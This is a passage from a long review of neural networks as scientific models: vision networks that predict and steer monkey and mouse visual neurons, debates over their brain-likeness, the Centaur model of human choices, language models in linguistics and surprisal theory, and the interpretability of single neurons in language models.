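The network's top layer scored 48.5% for the typical IT site, nearly twice the score of the best earlier model. The layer below scored 51.7% for V4, better than the top or bottom layer. The order of the layers therefore partly matched the order of the brain areas. Yamins and colleagues also tested an imaginary observer that knew every object's category. This observer predicted IT less well than the network did and barely predicted V4, so knowing the categories could not account for the network's success.

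### Designing images to control neurons

A network that predicts a neuron's response to an image can also help design images that raise the predicted response. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the prediction. If brightening one pixel slightly would add 0.2 spikes a second and brightening another would remove 0.1, the program brightens the first and darkens the second. It then repeats the process on the new image.

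Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a network to create images that made chosen V4 sites more active than natural images do. They could also control several sites largely independently, even when the sites responded to overlapping parts of the scene. The control was imperfect, but they expect more accurate networks to improve it.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, extended this approach to IT, using changes to photographs that people can barely see. Each experiment took two days:

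1. On the first day, they recorded how a small group of IT sites, usually ten, responded to natural images.
2. Overnight, they fitted the network to those sites and used it to alter a new set of photographs. The aim was to raise the activity of a chosen site, or produce a chosen pattern across sites, with little other change.
3. On the second day, they showed the monkey the original and altered photographs and compared the responses.

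In one experiment they recorded seven sites and targeted three of them in turn, using 50 photographs.

| Target site | Response to original photographs (spikes per second) | Average response to altered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54–294 | 514 |
| 2 | 78–223 | 252 |
| 3 | 27–164 | 152 |

On average, the altered photographs raised responses at the first two sites above their usual maximum, and at the third close to it. Responses at the other sites usually changed little.

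When the target was a pattern across ten sites, the intended effect for a single image was about 2.5 times as large as the side effects. Averaging across images raised the ratio to almost five, because some of the side effects cancelled out. The researchers also divided the MIT logo into eleven patterns of activity and produced a recognisable version of it in a monkey's IT cortex.

The effects were smaller and the control less precise than the network predicted, although it ranked the patterns roughly correctly by how easy they would be to produce. Preliminary tests suggested that lowering activity is harder than raising it. Each photograph also needed its own alteration, since the network predicted that adding the same one to every photograph would have no effect on average. Gaziv and colleagues measured side effects only at the recorded sites, so the activity of other nearby neurons may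 have changed too.

### A digital twin of the mouse's visual cortex

With enough recordings, researchers can train a network to predict neurons' responses directly, without a recognition task or the wiring map used in the fly simulations. Such a model is often called a digital twin, because experimenters can test it in place of the animal. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained one on the responses of about 66,000 neurons in eight mice to more than 900 minutes of natural video.

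The model has four parts. One uses the direction of the mouse's eyes to work out what it sees, and another tracks its running and the size of its pupils. The core, by far the largest part, combines this information. The last part predicts each neuron's activity from a weighted sum of the core's outputs. For a new mouse, Wang and colleagues kept the trained core fixed and fitted only the other parts.

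Accuracy was a correlation, adjusted so that a perfect model would score 1. With the shared core, less than 30 minutes of video from each new mouse was enough for a typical score above 0.65 on unseen videos. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour.

The model also predicted responses to stimuli missing from its training, including still images, flashing dots, moving dots and drifting striped patches. For the striped patches, it scored above 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video from the new mouse. It also estimated the angle of lines or edges to which a neuron responds most. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences, its estimates typically differed from the measured angle by 4 degrees. These results are good evidence under the prediction test, because the new stimuli look very different from natural video.

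The core also transfers from one mouse to another. But the model covers only parts of the visual system in mice that watch passively, and some of its estimates differ from conventional measurements. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* notes that the model tends to place the area of the screen a neuron responds to closer to the centre than those measurements do. This could be an error in the model or a limitation of the conventional method, which assumes that responses are linear.

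### Where networks and people differ

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue that good predictions do not show that a network sees as a brain does. They borrow Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin's example of a digital clock, which can predict a mechanical clock perfectly even though the two work differently. To find out whether a network and a brain share a mechanism, they call for controlled experiments that change one property of an image at a time.

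Such experiments have revealed large differences:

- People recognise objects mainly by shape. When researchers gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, people still saw a cat, while a network chose "elephant" with 63.9% confidence.
- Networks that do use shape tend to use local details. Making the outline of a silhouette jagged harms them more than rearranging its parts, and the opposite is true of people.
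- Researchers added pixels to photographs in positions that matched the correct labels. Networks learned to use the pixels and ignore the objects, even when the clue was a single pixel that people could hardly see.
- Some patterns mean nothing to people, but networks label them as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence.

Images that a network confuses but people can tell apart are especially informative. In one experiment, people learned to identify figures made of connected lines, then saw two altered versions of each. One version moved two lines slightly but kept the relations between the lines, and people often mistook it for the original. The other changed fewer pixels but moved a line from above its neighbour to below it, and people rarely mistook it for the original. Networks confused both versions with the original, even after training on such relations. *Severe testing of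 deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) suggests that the networks track the parts, which are enough to predict the label in training, while people infer that the arrangement of the parts explains the label.

An earlier study reported that people could often guess how a network would label the meaningless patterns. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed that study's data and ran five new experiments. They found that agreement between people and networks was much weaker than the earlier study had suggested, and that it disappeared for patterns made by some methods.

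A network can also resemble the brain while relying on different features of an image. Bowers and colleagues describe a test that compares which pairs of images two systems treat as similar. A network that classified photographs by patches of pixels added to them matched monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. It matched only when the experimenters placed the patches far apart for categories that IT represents as very different. Natural photographs are unlikely to contain such an arrangement, but they do contain other clues, such as texture, that usually go with shape.

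### The replies

DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) object in *Let's move forward* that Bowers and colleagues reject the leading models without producing alternatives. They think a scientific account of vision needs models that take images as input and a common way to compare those models. They helped develop Brain-Score, a public set of tests that rates networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour, and say its community is adding new comparisons.

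In their response, Bowers and colleagues deny that they want researchers to abandon neural networks. They want researchers to use models to explain rather than predict, and they don't think a serious model of vision must take images as input. Some psychological theories, for example, explain how people combine parts into objects but cannot process a photograph.

The two sides could agree on more than this suggests, since a public test can include a controlled experiment. However, Brain-Score averages over an experiment's conditions. It included one study that compared photographs with line drawings, but the overall score doesn't show whether a network fails on the drawings.

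Some of the failures may also be temporary. Wichmann and colleagues (2023), in another commentary on the critique, point out that some newer networks prefer shape to texture much as people do, and some match or outperform people on many kinds of distorted image. Networks' mistakes have also become somewhat more like people's. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* describes a controlled experiment in which networks and people responded in the same way to changes in the strength of the visual signal. It suggests that the similarity may come from the stimulus itself, in which case it would tell us little about the mechanism.

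### Better recognition without better brain prediction

Yamins and colleagues' results suggested that engineers would produce better models of the brain simply by improving image recognition. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley and colleagues, 2023) reported that this was no longer happening. According to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), the best predictions of IT on Brain-Score improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. At that point the predictions explained about half of the variance, and more accurate networks did worse.

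Linsley, Feng and Serre also tested hundreds of publicly available networks on a different set of IT recordings. Of these, 111 recognised objects as accurately as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, released in 2023, predicted the recordings no better than a network from 2019.

The likely reason is that the newer networks use different clues from people. In an online game, people marked the parts of photographs they considered useful for recognition. The most accurate networks relied more on other things, such as backgrounds and watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the marked parts, the networks predicted IT significantly better.

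Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions. Their scores are correlations adjusted for noise, so they are not directly comparable with percentages of variance. They summarised the results with two curves:

brain score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behaviour score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

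C is the number of calculations used in training, in units of 10¹³. By these formulas, raising the number of calculations from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ lifts the brain score only from 0.42 to 0.45, but the behaviour score from 0.39 to 0.54. The brain score cannot exceed 0.48, while the behaviour score keeps rising towards a perfect match with primates' pattern of confusions. If the trends continue, a network could make the same mistakes as a monkey without matching the monkey's neurons much better than today's networks do.

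*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), however, compared versions of DINOv3, a network that learns from unlabelled images, with recordings of human brain activity and found that larger versions matched the higher visual areas better. The similarity grew during training and was greater for networks trained on ordinary photographs than for those trained on satellite images or pictures of cells. The networks, recordings and measures all differ from those in the monkey studies, so the plateau may not apply to every kind of training.

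A single score can hide important differences. Even networks with random weights, which can't recognise anything, often predict brain activity fairly well. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) used scans of eight people who had viewed the same photographs. Some trained and untrained networks predicted the scans about equally well, but they captured different parts of the brain's response. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) proposes comparing models with brains more strictly, by checking whether a model's similarity to several visual areas follows the same pattern as one brain's similarity to another's.

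### Task, architecture and learning rule

Defenders of these models argue that a network can explain the visual cortex even if nobody can interpret its weights. Blake Richards and colleagues proposed in 2019 that neuroscientists should explain brain circuits by their task, architecture and learning rule, much as Lillicrap and Kording suggest for artificial networks. On this view, IT neurons respond as they do because a layered system had to become good at recognising objects. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins add that similar pressures produce similar solutions, which would mean that a successful network resembles the visual cortex in how it works as well as in its output.

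The 2014 results suggest that task and architecture both matter. Perfect knowledge of the categories was not enough to predict IT, and many layered networks that recognised objects badly also predicted it badly. Gokce and Schrimpf's results fit this, since training on handwritten digits barely improved the match with the brain, while training on varied photographs improved it considerably.

The evidence about the learning rule is much weaker. Yamins and colleagues drew weights at random and adjusted their overall spread, along with settings such as the number of layers, while later researchers usually trained every weight by backpropagation. Both methods produced networks that predict IT responses, so success at prediction doesn't show how the brain learns.

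Similar pressures do seem to produce similar networks. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, different architectures ended up with similar scores once they had enough training data. But those scores were well short of a full match with the brain, which suggests that labelling photographs is not the pressure that shaped it. Bowers and colleagues make the related point that systems rarely evolve for a single purpose. People also use vision to reach for things, judge distances and reason about how objects fit together. As the clock and pizza algorithms show, even one task can have more than one good solution. A harder task may have fewer, but networks can still recognise photographs by relying on texture.

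### What control through an opaque model shows

The network's partial success on the control test answers part of the critique. If the network predicted neural activity only because texture and shape go together in ordinary photographs, images designed using its predictions should often have failed to change that activity as intended. They largely succeeded in V4 and IT, so the network must have captured a good deal about which changes to an image affect these neurons.

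But the method needs only the relation between pixels and responses. A network could therefore help experimenters control a neuron even if it predicted the neuron's responses with a different algorithm from the brain's, just as someone could use the crossed algorithm to control a network that didn't follow it. The experimenters also had to run the network again for every photograph, because they had no rule of their own for choosing the changes. One of Bashivan's team said in Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* that the model is useful "whether you understand how the model works or not".

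Using a model to control a neuron is therefore evidence that the model correctly describes what drives that neuron, but not that anyone understands how the visual cortex recognises a cat. To predict what a monkey would see or do after a change in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), researchers would also need to know how the rest of the brain uses IT's signals.

An opaque model can still lead people to explanations they can state, as the fly simulation did. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used a predictive model to study neurons whose receptive fields have two parts. Such a neuron prefers a fixed pattern in one part and tolerates variation in the other. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used digital twins to screen more than a million images per neuron, which would be impossible in a living animal,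 and to design images that excite or suppress each neuron. This study relied mainly on simulated responses, checked against other models, so animal experiments still need to confirm that the neurons behave this way.

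## Language models as models of human thought: Centaur

Psychologists have usually modelled one mental ability at a time. A theory of how people choose between gambles, for example, doesn't cover how they plan or remember a list. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a single language model that predicts people's choices in a wide range of experiments. Like the image-recognition networks that predict neurons' activity, it often predicts well even though nobody can get an explanation by reading its weights.

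### Fine-tuning on ten million choices

Binz and colleagues assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote each experiment as text, with instructions followed by a record of what a participant saw and did. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose between two slot machines, and the record lists each choice and the points won or lost.

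They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, which means they trained the existing model further on these texts. They left Llama's own weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. Only errors in predicting participants' responses counted in training, so the model did not have to learn to reproduce the instructions.

Centaur's rivals were models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. A typical one for slot machines, the Rescorla–Wagner model, keeps an estimated value V for each machine. It updates the value after each reward r, and prefers the machine with the higher value:

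new V = V + α(r − V)

probability of choosing machine 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V₁ − V₂)))

Every number in this model has a psychological meaning. For example, α is the speed of learning and β is the strength of the preference. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 2.5 and both machines start with a value of 0.5. A reward of 1 from the first machine raises its value to 0.75 and the chance of choosing it again to 65%. If it then pays nothing, its value falls to 0.375 and the chance of choosing it to 42%.

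### New people, stories and tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. The score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to a participant's actual choice. Lower scores are better, and giving two options equal probability scores 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
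| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For new participants, these scores correspond to a typical probability of 64% for Centaur, 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

The other rows show how Centaur did on experiments that were not in its training data. Psych-101 includes a game about spaceships that travel to planets in search of treasure, and the new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. The third test added an option to a slot-machine task. Guessing among three options scores 1.10, so the specialised model did only slightly better than chance. The last test used questions based on a law school admission test, and Psych-101 contains no experiments on logical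 reasoning.

These results are good evidence under the prediction test, but the comparison favours Centaur. Psychologists usually fit a specialised model to some of a person's choices and test it on that person's other choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that testing on entirely new people puts such models at a disadvantage.

Binz and colleagues also report that fine-tuning made Centaur's activations better predictors of human brain activity. They scanned 94 people playing the treasure game and predicted each brain region's activity from a weighted sum of the model's activations. Centaur's activations consistently gave better predictions than Llama's. But when five people read 1,000 sentences in a scanner, fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007 on average, and the gain was not significant in any single layer. A specialised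 model predicted brain activity during the treasure game much less well than Centaur, which Binz and colleagues attribute to the richness of Centaur's representations. However, Centaur gives the regression far more quantities to combine than a model with a few variables does, so its better fit is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Superhuman memory and missing instructions

Jeffrey Bowers had criticised network models of vision on similar grounds, and he and his colleagues tested Centaur outside the range of human performance. According to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven, and it could be made to respond with reaction times of one millisecond. The reaction times may show only that Centaur will write down an impossible number, since its output is text.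 The digit recall is more damaging because Psych-101 includes a digit-memory task, yet training on people's answers did not give Centaur their memory limit.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, asked whether Centaur needs to know what the task is. They took the four tasks on which it predicted people best and changed the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of events and choices.
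- They replaced the instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time.
- They removed everything except the choices.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks with either of the first two changes, and on two tasks when given only the choices.

One likely reason is that people's choices contain patterns that have little to do with the task. Suppose a participant repeats the previous choice 80% of the time. A model that uses only this pattern gives the actual choice a probability of 0.8 or 0.2, and its average score is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50. That is much better than guessing, even though the model has no information about whether the participant is planting trees or playing a slot machine.

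The order to choose J is a less convincing test. The text still contained the participant's real choices, which were often not J, so a good predictor should soon learn to ignore the order. The test with only the choices avoids this problem. It shows that, on some tasks, a model can outperform the specialised models without any description of the task, so outperforming them is not enough to show that Centaur understands what participants are doing. Centaur did predict best with the original text in all four tasks, so it makes some use of the context.

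### Predicting the next choice and playing alone

In most of the tests by Binz and colleagues, Centaur saw a person's real choices up to that point and predicted the next one. Namazova and colleagues argue that a model of a person should also behave like one when it sees only its own earlier choices. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and they swap odds after 50 rounds. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right about most of a person's choices, because people switch machines only occasionally. But when the model plays the game itself, it may never switch, even after the odds change.

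Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on this task. It predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the switch. In some runs it stuck to the first machine throughout, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama behaved more like the reference data, although those data came from a Rescorla–Wagner model, not people.

They found a similar problem with human data in the horizon task, which is part of Psych-101. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur did not show this effect. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, participants have to discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes. A specialised model predicted people better and behaved more like them. Centaur more often kept using an old rule or abandoned a correct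 one.

Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the horizon task alone, with more favourable results. It averaged 54.12 points against 52.78 for people, and it seemed to explore to a similar degree. Binz and colleagues compared total reward and a fitted exploration parameter, whereas Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur chose the better machine with different numbers of choices left. A model can match people on average and still lack an effect they show, but the disagreement about exploration remains unresolved.

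### Using Centaur to repair a readable model

*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even if the model did behave like a person, it is unclear what theoretical insight would follow. Olivia Guest, a computational cognitive scientist, told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur's predictive ability is "a red herring", because Marcel Binz and colleagues had not built it from a theory of cognition. Binz agreed that Centaur does not yet provide a new theory, "at least not out of the box", but hopes it can serve as a benchmark for new theories.

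The Nature paper includes an example of how this could work. Participants judged which of two products was better from the approvals of four experts, who were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a description of the participants' strategy. According to this description, people choose the product with more approvals and use the best expert's opinion to break ties.

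They turned this rule into a model and scored it by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters:

AIC = 2 × number of parameters − 2 × ln(likelihood of the choices)

The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, where lower is better, so people's choices were more predictable than the rule suggested. Binz and colleagues then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In one, the best and worst experts approved product A, and every expert except the best approved product B. The rule picks B by three approvals to two, but the participant chose A. In the other cases, people similarly preferred a product that had fewer approvals but that a better expert had approved.

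Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting approvals and following the best available expert. In the example, A wins if the best expert's approval counts for more than two ordinary ones. The new model, which people can read, scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

*Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) automates the process. A program finds the choices where Centaur does clearly better than the current model, and a language model rewrites the current model's code to account for them. After five rounds, the new models averaged 80.7, and the best scored 71.7. Many of the new models gave extra weight to the best expert.

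This is the strongest reply to the charge that Centaur contributes nothing to theory, although the short model provides the explanation, not Centaur. But the method reveals whatever Centaur can predict, which may include habits such as repeating the last answer. The automated version fitted and scored its models on the same choices, so predicting a new experiment would be a harder test.

### Networks with one to four units

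In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) used predictive networks small enough to interpret. A recurrent network carries its activations from one step to the next, so it can learn from a series of choices and rewards. Ji-An and colleagues found that networks with only one to four units often outperformed classical models of how people and animals learn to make decisions.

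A network with one unit has a single number for its memory. Researchers can plot how each choice and outcome changes that number, and read the strategy from the curves. In the Rescorla–Wagner model with α = 0.5, for example, a reward always moves a machine's value halfway to 1, which gives a straight line:

new V = 0.5 + 0.5V

If the tiny network's curve were flatter at high values, its memory would depend less on what happened before, and someone could describe how the straight-line model was wrong. Nobody can draw such a plot for Centaur's thousands of activations. But tiny networks don't provide a single account of 160 different experiments, and a readable strategy that predicts choices may be only one of several that do.

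### Language models as model systems

Linguists have a similar dispute about language models in general. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) claim that these models can serve as model systems for human language, somewhat as mice do for human disease. They don't think the models replace linguistic theory.

Their case starts with evidence that the models learn grammar. A fairer test than comparing unrelated sentences is to change one word, because rare words also lower a sentence's probability. GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", which is grammatical but uses rarer words. In a one-word test, a model that follows English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", although the nearest noun is singular. GPT-2 got nearly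 all sentences of this kind right.

The journal published 25 commentaries. The harshest, *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), calls the models useless for linguistics because they need vast amounts of data and analyse only strings of words. It adds that people readily distinguish real languages from impossible ones. Futrell and Mahowald reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that a system trained on strings can still learn the structure behind them, as children do from sound. They also cite experiments in which every impossible variant of English was harder for models to learn than English.

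Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, accepts that language models are useful but denies that they are model systems at any of Marr's levels. Resnik holds that the parts of a model must correspond to parts of the thing it represents.

At the implementational level, the case against language models as models of human thought is strong. Resnik points out that the research behind today's models deliberately gave up biological detail in favour of whatever worked. Futrell and Mahowald accept that the differences from the brain are important, but reply that vision networks resemble the brain in some respects and that details of the transformer architecture resemble models of working memory.

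Cao and Yamins argue that similar pressures produce similar solutions, and Futrell and Mahowald extend this argument to language at the algorithmic level. Resnik replies that language breaks down into very different subproblems, and that sharks find prey by electric fields while dolphins use echoes. Computer programs can also solve the same problem in different ways. In the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. A program that works forwards needs eight additions to reach the tenth number, while a simple recursive one repeats earlier work and needs 54.

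Futrell and Mahowald think psychologists have exaggerated the separation between the subproblems. They add that scientists who study dolphins would learn a lot from sharks whose brains they could easily examine, even if the mechanisms differed. This is a good reason to study language models, but it defends a weaker claim than the one Resnik rejects, because a comparison can be useful without the matching parts that Resnik requires of a model.

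Resnik doubts that one elegant computational-level principle can explain language, since evolution adapts old parts to new uses. Even if such a theory fitted people's behaviour, researchers would still have to connect it to a plausible process in the brain. Futrell and Mahowald extend Dennett's view of beliefs to grammar. They think grammar may be a real pattern in both people and language models without matching any single mechanism. This would justify describing both with the same grammar, but it would not show that they process sentences in the same way.

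### Word probabilities and reading difficulty

Surprisal theory, which links how hard a word is to process with how unexpected it is, makes the disagreement more concrete:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits. The theory predicts that reading time rises linearly with surprisal. Language models supply the probabilities, and studies in many languages have found that less predictable words take longer to read.

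Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, compare surprisal theory to a theory from the 1960s that measured a sentence's difficulty by the number of grammatical transformations needed to produce it. The earlier theory produced some lasting results but failed as a general account. They argue that surprisal, too, is an overall measure of difficulty that leaves out the steps by which people understand a sentence. For example, language models' probabilities do not fully capture how people react when a sentence reverses who did what to whom, or how much difficulty some grammatical structures cause.

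The theory's supporters can reply that it belongs to the computational level and was never meant to describe those steps. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that this reply is inadequate, because some set of probabilities will fit any pattern of difficulty. Suppose three possible next words have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3. Dividing 2⁻¹, 2⁻² and 2⁻³ by their sum, 0.875, gives probabilities of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The surprisals are then 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81, so each difficulty equals the surprisal plus 0.19. The same calculation works for any difficulties. The theory therefore needs an independent reason to use one set of probabilities, such as an argument that a rational reader would have those expectations.

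Choosing a language model because it fits human reading times does not provide that reason. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) adds that researchers who choose this way have already picked an algorithm, and should find out what that algorithm encodes before calling it a computational-level account. Using better language models doesn't settle the matter either. Resnik cites work in which larger models fitted reading times less well.

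Nair and Phillips would rather build models of the process itself. One approach is predictive coding, in which each stage of processing predicts the activity of the stage below and passes on only the errors. Nair and Resnik helped develop a model of this kind, which Nair and Phillips say predicts reading data about as well as language models of similar size. Its quantities also correspond to proposed steps in comprehension, so experimenters can test those steps separately.

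## What single neurons in a language model mean

Nobody assigned a meaning to the activations of a language model. The most direct way to look for one is to study the model's units one at a time. A transformer alternates attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, with MLP layers, which process each token separately. The model's neurons are the hidden units of the MLP layers.

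The model keeps a running list of numbers for each token. A neuron calculates its activation from that list, multiplies a fixed set of weights by the activation and adds the result back to the list. Researchers can therefore ask what makes a neuron fire and what it adds when it does.

### Reading a neuron

The usual method starts with what makes the neuron fire:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record the neuron's activation at every token.
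2. Collect the passages with the highest activations and write a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a person or another model, who uses it to predict the neuron's activation on new text.
4. Compare the predicted activations with the real ones.

Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "We love diy home repairs" are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. Someone who knows only the description "the word diy" predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. This prediction's correlation with the real activations is 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The description "enthusiasm for hobbies" might lead to a prediction of 0, 5, 5, 0 and 0, with a correlation of only 0.53.

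In 2023 researchers at OpenAI automated these steps by having one language model describe the neurons of another, GPT-2 XL, an early model with 307,200 neurons. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that it found about 1.7% of the neurons (roughly 5,200) interpretable by its most generous measure. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

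### Three concepts in two neurons

Many neurons seemed unreadable because they responded to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One neuron that Bricken and colleagues describe responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The best-known example is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, describes a neuron in that network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

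The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons. Suppose a network has to store three concepts, A, B and C, in two neurons whose activations can be negative. It can place them 120 degrees apart on a circle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads each concept by multiplying the two activations by the concept's own two numbers and adding the products.

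| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer replaces negative readings with zero, it recovers a single concept perfectly. When two of the three concepts occur together, each comes through at half strength, and when all three occur, they cancel out. This effect, called interference, gets worse with more concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates superposition with five concepts in two neurons. If the concepts are evenly spaced round a circle, two that aren't neighbours add up to a weaker version of the one between them, so the network may detect a concept that isn't there.

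Whether it is worthwhile for concepts to share neurons depends on how rare the concepts are. If three concepts each appear independently 1% of the time, two or more appear together in only about 3 cases in 10,000, compared with half of all cases if each appears 50% of the time. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes small artificial networks in which the most common and important concepts get their own neurons and rarer ones share. It also found clear examples of both arrangements in language models.

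Under superposition, assigning a meaning to each neuron would not work, since neither neuron in the example stands for a single concept. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed concepts before trying to interpret the model.

But a neuron can look mixed for other reasons. Suppose a network stores only two concepts in two neurons, as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both concepts, yet the concepts don't interfere. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that a model may also use a concept that the people studying it don't recognise. For example, a pattern that tracked entropy might look like a jumble to someone who had never studied thermodynamics.

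### The cat and car neuron reread

Cammarata came to think that something similar had happened with the cat and car neuron. In the essay, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata describes looking again at a familiar grid of images, asking what they might all share, and seeing almost at once that it was a V shape. The neuron also fires for foxes' faces and the corner of a pool table but, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the new version makes clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

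"V shape" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it also covers the pool table. But a clever reader can find something in common between almost any set of things. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, then reveals that they are all made in Italy. We can test such a description on cases that weren't used to find it. If "made in Italy" is right, the neuron should respond to Italian coffee machines but not to a Japanese sports car.

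Cammarata's case against superposition in InceptionV1 rests on stronger evidence than one relabelled neuron. *Zoom In* had also shown a car detector whose signal spread into a set of dog neurons, apparently to store information about the car for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, which leaves no reason to call it storage. Cammarata knows of no other published example.

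Cammarata also retrained the network with architectural improvements, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the new version. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, Cammarata found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. Superposition would be expected to cause more mixing in smaller networks, because they have less room. These results are good evidence that superposition was not the main problem in this network, though a language model has far more to store.

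Cammarata proposes that most of the apparent mixing of meanings in language model neurons comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Other apparent mixtures turn out to be related on closer reading. A neuron in a large model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses containing Base64, a code that turns "pri" into "cHJp". The decoded addresses also contained "pr" words.

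### What the percentages count

The essay's most quoted figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. About 90% of its "neuron poles" had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Hindustan Times also reports an audit of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had studied.

| Audit | Model | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
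| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons that were interpretable by the most generous automatic measure | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |

A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's range. In many recent models, including Qwen, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u:

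activation = g / (1 + e^(−g)) × u

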